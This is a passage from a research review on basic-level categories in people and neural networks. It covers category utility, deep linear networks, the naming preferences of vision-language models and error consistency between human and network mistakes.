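The defence works only if the two categories have different lists of features. The footnote refers to attributes common to the category, and most animals in the sample have neither wings nor feathers. If eyes are the only feature counted for "animal", its total falls to 1.00, below the total for "bird". However, this result comes from the rule that admits only features most members have, which is a threshold on category validity, P(feature | category), and not from cue validity.

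The total also depends on how finely people divide the features. Suppose 20 of the 200 birds are robins and no other animal in the sample has a red breast. The total for "robin" is then 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 1.00 = 1.19. If the list also includes a song that only robins sing, the total rises to 2.19, which is higher than the total for "bird". The claim looks plausible for the students' lists because they contained few such features for most subordinate categories.

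According to the footnote, the measure also ignores how common each category is. It can therefore avoid Murphy's inequality, which holds only for true probabilities. If birds and other animals counted as equally common, the cue validity of wings for "bird" would be 0.87. If animals and plants also counted as equally common, and a tenth of plants had winged seeds, the value for "animal" would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. But the result then depends on which contrasting categories the researcher chooses.

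### Combining the two validities

Category validity has the opposite fault. Douglas Medin pointed out in 1983 that it generally favours the most specific categories, because their members vary least. A robin is more likely to fly than a bird is, because some birds, such as penguins, cannot fly.

In the same year, G. V. Jones suggested multiplying the two validities. The table shows all three measures for wings, assuming that all 20 robins have them.

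| | Animal | Bird | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Category validity | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The product is highest in the middle of the hierarchy. Jones then assigned each feature to the level where its product was highest and counted the features at each level. Eyes would go to "animal", wings and feathers to "bird", and the red breast to "robin". "Bird" would have the most features, so it would be the basic category.

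Corter and Gluck consider the idea promising but find two of its steps arbitrary. Many formulas give a high score to a category that does well on both validities, and Jones gave no strong reason to choose multiplication. It is also unclear why a feature should count in favour of only one level.

### Category utility as a guessing game

Corter and Gluck begin instead with what categories are useful for. Knowing an item's category helps a person guess its features, and they measure the improvement as follows:

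1. A person who knows nothing about an item guesses that it has a feature as often as the feature occurs, with probability P(feature). People tend to match probabilities in this way in experiments. The guess is unrelated to the particular item, so the chance that the person guesses "yes" and is right is P(feature) × P(feature), or P(feature)².
2. If the person learns that the item belongs to the category, the same reasoning gives P(feature | category)².
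3. The gain is the difference between these two numbers. It arises only when the item belongs to the category, so it is multiplied by P(category).
4. Adding the gains for all the features gives the category's utility.

category utility = P(category) × sum over features of (P(feature | category)² − P(feature)²)

One example in the literature calculates the category utility of "tabloid" among newspapers. All newspapers use black ink. Pictures appear on the covers of 90% of tabloids and 60% of newspapers in general, and 33% of newspapers are tabloids. The category utility of "tabloid" is therefore 0.33 × ((1 − 1) + (0.81 − 0.36)) = 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.15. Black ink has perfect category validity but contributes nothing, because a reader could have guessed it for any newspaper.

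This score counts only correct guesses that a feature is present. For attributes with several exclusive values, such as eye colour, the formula adds up the gains for all the values. Treating "picture" and "no picture" as two such values changes the gain to 0.33 × (0.82 − 0.52) = 0.10, so the result depends partly on how the researcher describes the items.

For wings, the category utility of "bird" is 0.20 × (0.95² − 0.30²) = 0.16. "Robin" gets only 0.02, because so few animals are robins. "Animal" gets zero, because everything in the sample is an animal, so the word adds no information. The measure penalizes categories that are too narrow as well as too broad, but only relative to a particular population of items.

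Category utility is closely related to information theory, which measures uncertainty about an attribute in bits:

uncertainty = −sum over values of P(value) × log₂ P(value)

Uncertainty is zero when one value is certain and greatest when all values are equally likely, which is also when a guesser does worst. Uncertainty about pictures on covers is 0.97 bits for newspapers in general and 0.47 bits for tabloids. Learning that a newspaper is a tabloid therefore removes 0.50 bits, and multiplying by 0.33 gives an average of 0.17 bits. The two measures nearly always rank categories in the same order.

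Corter and Gluck (2013), in *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization*, also describe a version in which the guesser learns when an item does not belong to the category. Hearing that an item is "not a tabloid" also changes the odds that it has a picture. Measured in bits, this version equals the information transmitted, in the information-theoretic sense, between the category and the attribute.

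### Tests with invented categories

Basic-level words tend to be short and common, and children learn them early, so the preference for them might have nothing to do with features. Experiments with invented objects and names remove these differences. In *Basic-level superiority in picture categorization*, Murphy and Smith (1982) used 16 drawings of imaginary tools that differed in handle, shaft, head and size. Participants learned names at three levels and then judged whether a name matched a drawing. Correct matches took 678 milliseconds at the middle level, 723 at the bottom and 879 at the top.

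Joachim Hoffmann and Ziessler shifted the preferred level experimentally in 1983. Three groups of people each learned a different hierarchy of eight drawings. In the first hierarchy, all members of a top-level category had the same outline, while in the other two, the drawings shared features only at lower levels. People were fastest at the top level in the first hierarchy, the middle level in the second and the bottom level in the third. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of features can determine the preferred level.

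The table shows which level each measure selects, according to the calculations by Corter and Gluck.

| Hierarchy | People's fastest level | Category utility | Category utility, including non-members | Product | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Middle | Middle | Middle and top tie | Top | Top |
| Hoffmann and Ziessler, first | Top | Top and middle tie | Top | Top | Top |
| Hoffmann and Ziessler, second | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle and top tie | Top |
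| Hoffmann and Ziessler, third | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom | Top | Top |

Category validity was the same at every level. Each tool has exactly one kind of handle, so the probabilities of the different kinds add up to 1 within any category, however varied its handles are.

The product fails for a similar reason. Half of the pounding tools have one type of handle, a quarter have a second type and a quarter have a third, and no cutting tool has any of the three. Each handle therefore has a cue validity of 1 for "pounding tool", and the products add up to 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. A category would also score 1 if all its members had the same handle and no other tool had it. Category utility squares the probabilities before adding them, which gives 0.375 for the mixed handles and 1 for the uniform ones.

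Neither version of category utility scored a wrong level above the right one, but each produced one tie, which Corter and Gluck count as a success. The ordinary version also gave the top and bottom levels of the tools almost the same score (0.31 and 0.30), although people's response times at those levels differed by 156 milliseconds.

A simpler rule fits the results for these four hierarchies better than category utility does. Going by Corter and Gluck's description of the drawings, people were always fastest at the most general level where all members of a category share at least one visible feature. This rule is close to Rosch and colleagues' original idea. The experiments therefore show that shared features matter, but not that people's preferences follow the category utility formula in particular.

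Natural categories are a harder test for the simpler rule, because all fruits share a few features, such as being edible. In 1984 Tversky and Hemenway published the feature lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments from the study by Rosch and colleagues. Corter and Gluck found that all nine basic categories, such as apple and guitar, had a higher category utility than the categories above and below them. The product was highest for the superordinate category in seven of the nine cases.

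But this analysis treated each superordinate category as the whole population, so "fruit" had a utility of zero by definition, like "animal" in the invented sample. The analysis therefore only tested basic categories against subordinate ones. When Corter and Gluck added an imaginary second superordinate category that shared no features with the first, only five of the nine basic categories still had the highest utility. "Fruit" now had a higher utility than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When they let the imaginary category share two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" again had the highest utility. Category utility can therefore explain the basic level of natural categories only if researchers know what else people are comparing them with.

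### Experts and penguins

The preferred level also depends on what a person knows. One participant in the 1976 study, a former airplane mechanic, listed many features of particular kinds of airplane that others left out. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, followed this up with dog and bird experts who had at least ten years of experience. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for specific kinds such as "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog", but in the other group's field they listed far fewer for the specific kinds.

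Bird experts used a specific name for 74% of the bird pictures, and dog experts did so for 40% of the dog pictures. The experts used specific names only 21% of the time outside their own field. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the two groups differed because birdwatchers practise identifying species, whereas dog experts usually handle and breed one or two kinds of dog.

Twelve experts of each kind then judged whether names matched pictures. The table gives their average times in milliseconds for correct names.

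| | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts judging dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts judging birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts judging birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts judging dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In their own field, experts categorized things about as fast at the subordinate level as at the basic level. Category utility can explain the direction of this change, since every extra feature a person knows about robins raises the utility of "robin". A birdwatcher may also compare birds mainly with other birds, in which case the word "bird" gives little information.

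Experts still see dogs as similar in overall shape, so "dog" remains the most general category whose members look alike. Tanaka and Taylor do not conclude that the basic level has moved. In the 1976 study, tests of shape, naming and speed all identified the same level, but for experts they do not. A claim that a category is basic for someone therefore has to specify the test.

Unusual members of a category are an exception even for people without special knowledge. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would recognize a beanbag chair or a penguin first as its own kind. In 1985 Murphy and Hiram Brownell confirmed that people are faster to verify that a picture shows a penguin than that it shows a bird. They explained the speed of a judgment by how specific a category is and how much it differs from its neighbours. The category "penguin" is both specific and distinctive, whereas "robin"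 is specific but similar to other kinds of bird.

Category utility does not predict this result, because it gives "bird" the same score whether the picture shows a robin or a penguin. It also weights each category's score by the category's frequency. If 1% of animals were penguins, no feature could add more than 0.01 to the score for "penguin", whereas wings alone add 0.16 to the score for "bird".

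## Which level of category networks learn first and name

Category utility measures how informative each level of a hierarchy is, but it does not predict the order in which a learner acquires the levels. Saxe and colleagues derived that order for a deep linear network that learns to predict the features of items. Given ordinary hierarchical data, the network learns the broadest distinctions first, whereas people prefer the middle level when naming things.

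### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The smallest example has four organisms and seven features.

| | Grow | Move | Roots | Fly | Swim | Bark | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network builds up the modes of this table, the simple patterns that add up to the whole. We can find their strengths by counting shared features. The canary has three features, and it shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. One mode weights all four organisms equally, so its strength is √(3 + 2 + 1 + 1), or √7. Another contrasts animals with plants, so the plants count negatively and the strength is √(3 + 2 − 1 − 1), or √3. The mode that contrasts the canary with the salmon has a strength of √(3 − 2), or 1, as does the mode that contrasts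 the oak with the rose.

The time needed to learn a mode of strength *s* is

deep network: (*τ*/*s*) × ln(*s*/*ε*)

shallow network: *τ* × ln(*s*/*ε*)

The shallow network has a single layer of weights from items to features. The constant *τ* is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Each mode starts with a tiny strength, *ε*, and learning counts as complete when the mode comes within *ε* of *s*. If *ε* is 0.0001, the times in units of *τ* are:

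| Mode | Strength | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

In the deep network, a mode's current strength is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so both grow very slowly while they are tiny. But the growth compounds at a rate proportional to *s*, so a mode with a somewhat larger *s* reaches its final strength much earlier. In the shallow network, growth doesn't compound, and every mode covers 63% of the distance to its final strength in the first *τ*, whatever that strength is.

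The gaps between stages cause temporary mistakes. After about 3.4*τ*, the deep network has learned most of the difference between animals and plants but little of the difference between the canary and the salmon. Its output for "the salmon can fly" rises to 0.43, then falls to zero as the network learns to tell the two animals apart. In the shallow network, this output stays at practically zero. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors with false beliefs that children cannot have learned from direct experience, such as the belief that worms have bones.

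The broad-to-narrow order, called progressive differentiation, does not depend on this table. Broader distinctions also always had stronger modes when features spread down a family tree, where each feature starts as present or absent at the top and has a small chance of switching along every branch. A nonlinear network that Timothy Rogers and James McClelland simulated in 2004 went through the same stages, from animals and plants to birds, fish, trees and flowers, and finally to individual kinds. The mathematical result assumes that the inputs for different items are unrelated, which is not true of photographs.

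### When the middle level would come first

The conflict with the human preference may be smaller than it looks. Saxe and colleagues point out that naming experiments test older children and adults, while the evidence that broad distinctions come first is from infants who cannot yet talk. But the infant evidence is mixed. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, cite a 1996 study in which three-month-olds distinguished tables from chairs and beds but showed no sign of distinguishing furniture from vehicles.

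Nor can the frequency of basic-level names fully explain the human preference, since people also show it for invented categories. Saxe and colleagues therefore asked what arrangement of features would make their network learn the middle level first. In a regular hierarchy, the squared strength of the distinction between a category and its neighbours is

an item's total similarity to members of its own category − its total similarity to members of one neighbouring category

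They conclude that the middle level can gain an advantage if neighbouring categories at that level are negatively similar, meaning that features common in one tend to be absent from the other. Suppose there are two chairs, two tables, two cars and two trucks. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to the other item of its kind, and any piece of furniture has a similarity of 0 to any vehicle. Only one value varies, which is the similarity both between a chair and a table and between a car and a truck.

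| Distinction | Squared strength if chair and table have similarity 0.2 | Squared strength if chair and table have similarity −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture against vehicles | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0 = 2.0 | 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0 = 1.2 |
| Chairs against tables | 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 |
| One chair against the other | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that, in any regular hierarchy of this kind, the network learns to tell chairs from tables before furniture from vehicles only if a chair is less similar to a table than to a car. If unrelated items such as a chair and a car have a similarity of zero, a negative similarity between the chair and the table meets this condition.

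Natural categories probably seldom meet that condition. In Rosch and Mervis's lists, the five most typical items of furniture had 13 features in common, and chairs are unlikely to share more than that with cars. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda et al., 2026) used a network trained on images alone to measure the similarity of pictures within 53 broader categories, such as birds, tools and furniture. The average was 0.27, compared with 0.12 when the same categories were filled with kinds of object chosen at random, so that "birds" might include kayaks and hummus. Different kinds within a real category are therefore usually more alike than unrelated kinds. These are averages, and some of the 53 categories, such as "bird", are themselves basic, so a few hierarchies could still be exceptions.

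A tie between the superordinate and middle levels is more plausible than a reversal. If chairs resemble tables no more than they resemble cars, the superordinate level has no structure of its own, and the linear network learns chairs, tables, cars and trucks at the same time. Hoffmann and Ziessler's second set of drawings seems to have had this structure, because its top-level categories had no shared features. People were fastest at the middle level with these drawings. They may therefore prefer the middle level without negative similarity, though the linear network would need it to learn that level strictly first.

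### How much structure a category needs

A category may also be too weak for the network to find at all. Saxe and colleagues considered categories that do not overlap, hidden in a large table of otherwise random features. Whether the network finds one depends on its coherence:

coherence = signal × (members × category features) / √(all items × all features)

signal = (*p* − *q*)² / (*q* × (1 − *q*))

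Here *p* is the probability that a member has one of the category's features, and *q* is the probability of a feature elsewhere in the table. For very large tables, the network learns nothing about a category whose coherence is 1 or less. Above 1, it learns the category more accurately as coherence rises.

Their example has 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a category of 40 items and 40 features. The signal is 1, as it would be if members had each of the category's features 40% of the time and other items had each 10% of the time. The coherence is 1,600/1,265 = 1.26, just above the threshold. A category of 35 items and 35 features would have a coherence of 0.97 and go undetected.

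In this example, 16 of the 40 members and 96 of the 960 other items have each feature, so each feature's cue validity is 16/(16 + 96) = 0.14. Someone who guessed the category from a single feature would be wrong six times out of seven. The network can do better because the 40 features tend to occur in the same items.

Saxe and colleagues say that the network can easily learn this category, but their formula suggests that the network would learn it poorly. The feature pattern it found would have a correlation of only about 0.43 with the true one. If members had each feature 70% of the time, the coherence would be 5.06 and the correlation 0.88.

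The formula multiplies the number of members by the number of features they share, so 160 items with 10 features in common are as coherent as 40 items with 40. This helps explain why broad categories do well in the linear network although their members share few features. But the formula does not apply directly to nested categories such as chairs and furniture, for which Saxe and colleagues use the strengths of the modes instead.

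### Training with basic-level labels

An image classifier also learns from labels, which can favour one level of category regardless of the features. ImageNet's usual 1,000 labels are mostly specific, and 118 of them are kinds of dog. Wang and Cottrell asked whether a network would learn these labels better if it learned basic-level ones first, as they believed children do. Crowd workers sorted ImageNet's 1,860 categories into superordinate, basic and subordinate levels, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand, producing 308 basic categories.

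They trained AlexNet on the 308 basic categories for 400,000 steps, then on the 1,000 specific ones for another 400,000. At the switch, each specific category inherited the output weights of its basic category, so every dog breed started with the weights for "dog". The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Training before the main run on 1,000 categories | Top-5 accuracy |
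|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 categories | 81.16% |
| 305 categories chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic categories, output weights not inherited | 81.48% |
| 308 basic categories, output weights inherited | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point improvement came from longer training. Basic labels added another 0.3 points, and inheriting the output weights added 0.7 more. Wang and Cottrell give one result for each condition, so the 0.3 could be due to chance. They also did not try training first on superordinate labels, such as "animal". The experiment suggests that coarse labels can prepare a network for finer ones, but not that the basic level does this better than a broader one.

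In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) used the same 308 categories to study how labels affect a network's representations. In a deeper convolutional network trained on the specific labels, the representations of dogs formed several separate clusters. Training on basic labels brought the breeds together. It also led the network to separate natural things from artificial ones, although the labels did not include that distinction. The network must have learned this broader grouping from the images or from similarities among the 308 categories.

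The representations of the network trained on basic labels also explained 57% of the variation in people's similarity ratings for pairs of images, compared with 38% for the network trained on specific labels. Training on specific labels and then tuning with basic ones also gave 57%, while the opposite order gave 41%. But an earlier network of a different design, trained only on specific labels, had done about as well as the best of these, so basic labels are not necessary for a good match.

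The researchers then simulated an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on learning new words. People who hear a Dalmatian called a "dax" often extend the word to other breeds, but they do so less after seeing three Dalmatians called "dax". Peterson and colleagues calculated how readily a network would extend the word to another image with

*e*^(−number of examples × distance from their average)

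and scaled the results so that the largest was 1. The network trained only on specific labels hardly extended the word beyond Dalmatians. Those trained with basic labels at any stage extended it to other dogs more readily, as people do. This part of the result came from training. The narrowing after three examples did not, because the formula multiplies the distance by the number of examples and so produces the narrowing by itself.

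### The names that vision-language models choose

Vision-language models can describe a picture using category names at any level. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They took 50 photographs from each of 565 categories in the Ecoset dataset and asked the models to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name. Llama used the name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

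Sawyer and colleagues regard anything above 50% as a human-like preference, which is a low bar given that about 99% of the names people used in the 1976 study by Rosch and colleagues were basic. The figures are not directly comparable, because counting words can overstate or understate how often a model uses basic-level names. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) notes that speakers often form subordinate names by combining words, as in "sports car", which would count as basic because it contains "car". Synonyms and mistakes count against the basic level, so the other 40% of Llama's answers are not necessarily more general or more specific names.

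The models also used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects. Llama's counts give rates of 63% and 59%, respectively. Sawyer and colleagues see a parallel with people, who tend to use specific names more often for artefacts.

They then asked each model to name the kind of expert who studies the object, declare itself one, and describe the object again. Basic names fell to 54% of Llama's answers and 49% of Molmo's. Human experts also use fewer basic names, but the limit on answer length may explain the models' drop. Answers could be no longer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the models now used some of these to introduce themselves, so the limit may have cut off some descriptions before the name appeared.

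In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake gave two earlier models, GPT-4V and LLaVA, expert roles through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. GPT-4V then named things in its assigned field more specifically, but LLaVA did not. In some cases GPT-4V also became less specific outside the field. As a bird expert, it called dogs "dog" more often than it did with no role.

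Leong and Lake conclude that GPT-4V normally behaves like someone with a middling level of expertise. The human experts in Tanaka and Taylor's study had learned many extra features of particular species and breeds, but a prompt does not give a model new experience with birds or take away its knowledge of dogs. GPT-4V's shift shows that wording can change the category level at which a model names the same picture, even when its knowledge stays the same.

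People recognize a penguin, an atypical bird, as a penguin faster than as a bird, so "bird" is not the natural first name for it. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), a study of object naming in Mandarin Chinese, notes that people vary more in what they call an object when it is less typical of a common name. A model that copies people should say "bird" for a robin and "penguin" for a penguin, whereas one with a fixed preference for the middle level should say "bird" for both. Sawyer and colleagues did not analyse typical and atypical members separately.

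A model may also choose a general name because it does not know the specific one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (November 2026) reported the accuracy of 18 models at different levels of biological classification.

| Level | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.725 |
| Class | 0.545 |
| Family | 0.382 |
| Genus | 0.247 |
| Scientific name | 0.123 |

This resembles the order in which the linear network learns, but guessing is also easier at the broad levels. Relative to a rule that ignores the image, the models achieved 45% of the possible improvement for phylum and 49% for class. The adjusted scores favour class, the level that includes "bird", one of the basic categories found by Rosch and colleagues. The difference is small and may partly reflect that names such as "Chordata" are rarer in ordinary text than "bird".

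Accuracy improved unevenly with model size. From the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL3 to the 38-billion-weight version, it rose by 18.7 points for class but only 6.5 for scientific names. When the models had to produce a common name without a list of options, they were right only 3.9% of the time on average.

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) used an easier test, in which a model chose between options such as albatross and gull. The model was right 90.75% of the time at the genus level and 99.76% at the class level. Specific names are harder in both tests, but how much harder depends on the question. A study of naming preferences should therefore first check that the model can recognize the object at every level.

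### Copied from text or found in the features

Sawyer and colleagues suggest that vision-language models acquire the basic-level preference from human data. This is plausible because people describing pictures of dogs mostly write "dog". But a model could also prefer "dog" because dogs look alike and differ from other animals. Ordinary photographs and English names cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same word.

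The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They connected a frozen image network, trained without text or labels, to a frozen language model, and trained only a small network between the two. The combined system learned to answer questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" for more than 1,200 specific categories. In the strictest version, training included no questions about broader categories. The researchers then asked the system whether new pictures contained a bird or an animal.

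The answers were scored with macro F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" and reaches 100 for perfect answers. The version with the largest language model scored 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer, so it could recognize birds although nobody had shown it a picture labelled "bird". Smaller versions also succeeded, but their scores fell close to chance when random numbers replaced what the language model had learned from text, so the link from "crow" to "bird" came from text.

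The score for broader categories also depended on visual similarity. When the researchers randomly reassigned names across all the pictures, so that "crow" might mean a kayak and "cardinal" might mean hummus, the score fell to 50.0. When they exchanged names only within a category, so that "crow" meant a penguin, the score was 79.8. Both versions kept the same relations between words, but only in the second did the pictures given bird names still look alike. Across the 53 broader categories, visual similarity also predicted the score, while how accurately the language model identified a category's members did not.

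Generalization was weaker for the broadest categories, of which there were only three. Xu and colleagues suggest that the language models' training text may have contained fewer sentences placing specific things in such broad categories.

These results show that text and visual structure work together when a model recognizes a broader category. They do not show which name the model would choose, because every question supplied the name. Learning names may also change a model's visual representations. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) taught vision-language models arbitrary names for shapes, such as "Mary" or "anchor", and found that tests of the models' internal representations became more accurate afterwards. A preference learned from text could therefore appear in the representations, so finding it there would not prove that it came from visual features.

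A decisive experiment would vary text and features separately. Hoffmann and Ziessler's drawings are a good starting point because people were fastest at a different level in each of the three hierarchies. A researcher could give the categories invented names and, as Xu and colleagues did, connect a language model to an image network trained without text. The researcher would pair the pictures equally often with names from each level, and would separately train copies of the language model on sentences about the invented objects, with each copy's text favouring a different level.

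The researcher would then record which names each model learned fastest and which it used when asked an open question:

| Result | Likely source of the preference |
|---|---|
| The preferred level changes with the text and not with the drawings | Copied from text |
| The preferred level changes with the drawings and not with the text | Feature structure |
| Both changes affect it | Both |

Another group should read texts that use all three levels equally often. If its preferred level still moved from top to middle to bottom across the three sets of drawings, as people's did, the features would be enough to produce the preference. If it learned the top level first with all three sets, it would behave more like the linear network on an ordinary hierarchy.

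## Do human findings predict network errors?

If findings about people carry over to networks, typicality ratings and people's mistakes should help predict which pictures a network will get wrong, what it will answer instead, and how confident it will be. Researchers have tested these predictions separately, with mixed results.

### Atypical pictures and rare ones

The simplest prediction is that networks misclassify atypical members of a category more often than typical ones. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) reports a test with strange-looking examples of familiar objects. The accuracy of convolutional networks trained on normal photographs fell much more on these pictures than on typical ones. One network misclassified some of the strange pictures with high confidence, although people categorized them correctly.

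This result does not separate typicality from rarity. A network may fail on a penguin because penguins look unlike most birds, or because it saw few penguins in training. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) goes part of the way by measuring the rarity of a whole category separately:

rarity of a category = −ln(share of training examples with that label)

A category with 10% of the examples has a rarity score of 2.3, and one with 1% has a score of 4.6. Every picture in a category has the same rarity, but atypicality varies from picture to picture. Atypicality here is a statistical estimate, not a human rating.

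The network was more overconfident about atypical inputs than about typical ones, even when its confidence in both was similar. In a hypothetical example, a network might have 90% confidence in its answers for 100 typical pictures and 100 atypical ones, but get 90 of the typical pictures right and only 75 of the atypical ones.

Rarity within a category is harder to rule out as a cause of errors on atypical members. The network that misclassified most blond men, for example, had seen few of them in training. A cleaner experiment would train one network on equal numbers of robins and penguins and another on mostly robins. If the first network still made more mistakes on penguins than on robins, the penguins' unusual appearance would matter even when they weren't rare.

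How long people hesitate may also predict network errors. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) had 473 people pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures. They compared people's response times with the uncertainty of several networks, calculated from how similar each network's representations of the three pictures were.

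The correlations between people's hesitation and a network's uncertainty were between 0.21 and 0.43 when two pictures came from one category and the third from another. They were at most 0.16 when all three pictures came from the same category, and at most 0.18 when they came from broadly different categories. Hesitation therefore partly predicted uncertainty at the boundary of a category, but predicted very little of it elsewhere.

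### Failing on the same pictures

Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time will agree on many pictures by luck. Error consistency measures how much they agree beyond that:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network classify the same 1,000 pictures.

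| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

They agree on 800 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives an expected agreement of 0.68. The error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes are unrelated.

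If the network and the person are equally accurate, this number means that the network behaves as if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 37.5% of the pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

The interpretation fails when the accuracies differ, since a network can then look less human just because it is more accurate. If the person is right 80% of the time and the network 95%, their errors overlap most when the person also misses every picture the network misses. The observed agreement is then 0.85 and the expected agreement 0.77, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.08/0.23 = 0.35. If either of them makes no mistakes, error consistency is zero however many the other makes.

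Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced the measure for comparing people with networks in 2020. They found that convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. A larger study in 2021 tested 52 networks and, in most conditions, four to six people on 17 kinds of altered photographs. The task was always to choose one of 16 categories. People still agreed with one another more than with any network. The network that agreed most with people was a version of CLIP.

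Neither study reported how uncertain its values were. Klein and colleagues estimated this for the 2021 data by resampling the pictures many times and recalculating everything. The difference between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks did not. Every network's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of networks stayed in the same order.

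The uncertainty is large because each picture contributes only a right or wrong answer. In a simulation with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in 2021. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per classifier and accuracies of around 75%.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low error consistency reported in 2020 to large differences in accuracy between people and networks. The paper compares networks with monkey brains, using decoders that infer a category from the activity in each. Error consistency averaged 0.13 between a network and a monkey, 0.23 between two networks, and 0.22 between two monkeys.

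Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tried to make the comparison fairer by grouping pictures according to how hard people find them. They used the human data from the 2021 benchmark, with 65 combinations of an alteration and a strength. The difficulty of each combination was

difficulty = (average on altered pictures − average on originals) / spread on originals

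where the averages are log odds of a correct answer. If people's accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, the log odds would fall from 2.94 to 1.10, and with a spread of 0.5 the score would be −3.7. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale. In 11 of the 65 combinations people did no better than chance, and the researchers left the hardest group out of the comparison with networks because nobody could recognize anything.

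With moderate alterations, CLIP-like models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and compares them using the attention operation found in language models.) With severe alterations, the vision transformers matched the CLIP-like models, but the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. No model came close to the agreement among people in either group.

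Xu and colleagues suggest that the families of network use different visual features. The ceiling on error consistency could also explain part of the pattern. Grouping pictures by human difficulty does not equalize the accuracy of people and networks, and the vision transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks on ordinary and lightly altered pictures. This may be partly why the transformers had lower error consistency. The ceiling is also low for convolutional networks that fail on almost every heavily blurred picture.

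People agreed less with one another as the alterations grew stronger. They tended to miss the same moderately altered pictures, which suggests that the picture determined the mistake, but mistakes on severely altered pictures depended more on the person. Human errors are therefore most useful for predicting network errors on moderately difficult pictures.

### How bad the mistakes are

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer was given. Calling a dog a cat counts the same as calling it a truck, though most people would consider the second mistake worse. People mostly confuse things within the same broader category, such as cats and dogs.

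Xu and colleagues also measured how often two classifiers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On moderately altered pictures, several networks matched people's wrong answers almost as often as people matched each other's, so an alteration that misled a person often misled the network in the same way. At low contrast, however, people and networks largely failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers.

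Some apparent network errors are faults in the labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on two sets of difficult ImageNet pictures that trained annotators had already relabelled. GPT-4o's answers matched the new labels for only 34% of the pictures. Annotators then reviewed the pictures again, with GPT-4o's answer included among other suggestions and its source hidden. They accepted that answer, either alone or along with the earlier label, for about half the pictures, which raised GPT-4o's measured accuracy to 55%. The share of faulty labels in ImageNet as a whole should be much smaller, because these pictures were unusually hard and seeing a plausible suggestion may have influenced the annotators.

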